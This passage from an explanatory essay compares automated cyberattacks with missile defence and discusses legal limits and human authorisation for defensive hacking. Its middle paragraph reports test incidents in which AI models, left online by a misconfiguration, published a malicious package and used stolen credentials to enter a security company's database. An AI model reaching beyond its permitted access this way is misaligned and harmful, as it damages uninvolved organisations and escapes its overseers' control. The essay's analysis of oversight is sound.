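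Private companies have less freedom, because breaking into an attacker's computer generally violates American computer-crime law, even if the company has identified the right attacker. The authorities may also need permission. In 2021 the FBI obtained a court's approval before removing hackers' back doors from hundreds of privately owned servers, which suggests that human authorisation is practical even for urgent defensive work on other people's machines.

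Limits on an automated attack can also fail through a simple mistake. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its AI models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Each test run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, so a person would have had time to intervene, but Anthropic found the incidents only when it searched the records afterwards.

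Automated cyberattacks differ most clearly from missile defence on the test of bounds. A ship's gun cannot hit anything beyond its range, whatever its software does, but a program with an internet connection can reach computers in any country. Its limits may depend on one network setting that nobody has checked.
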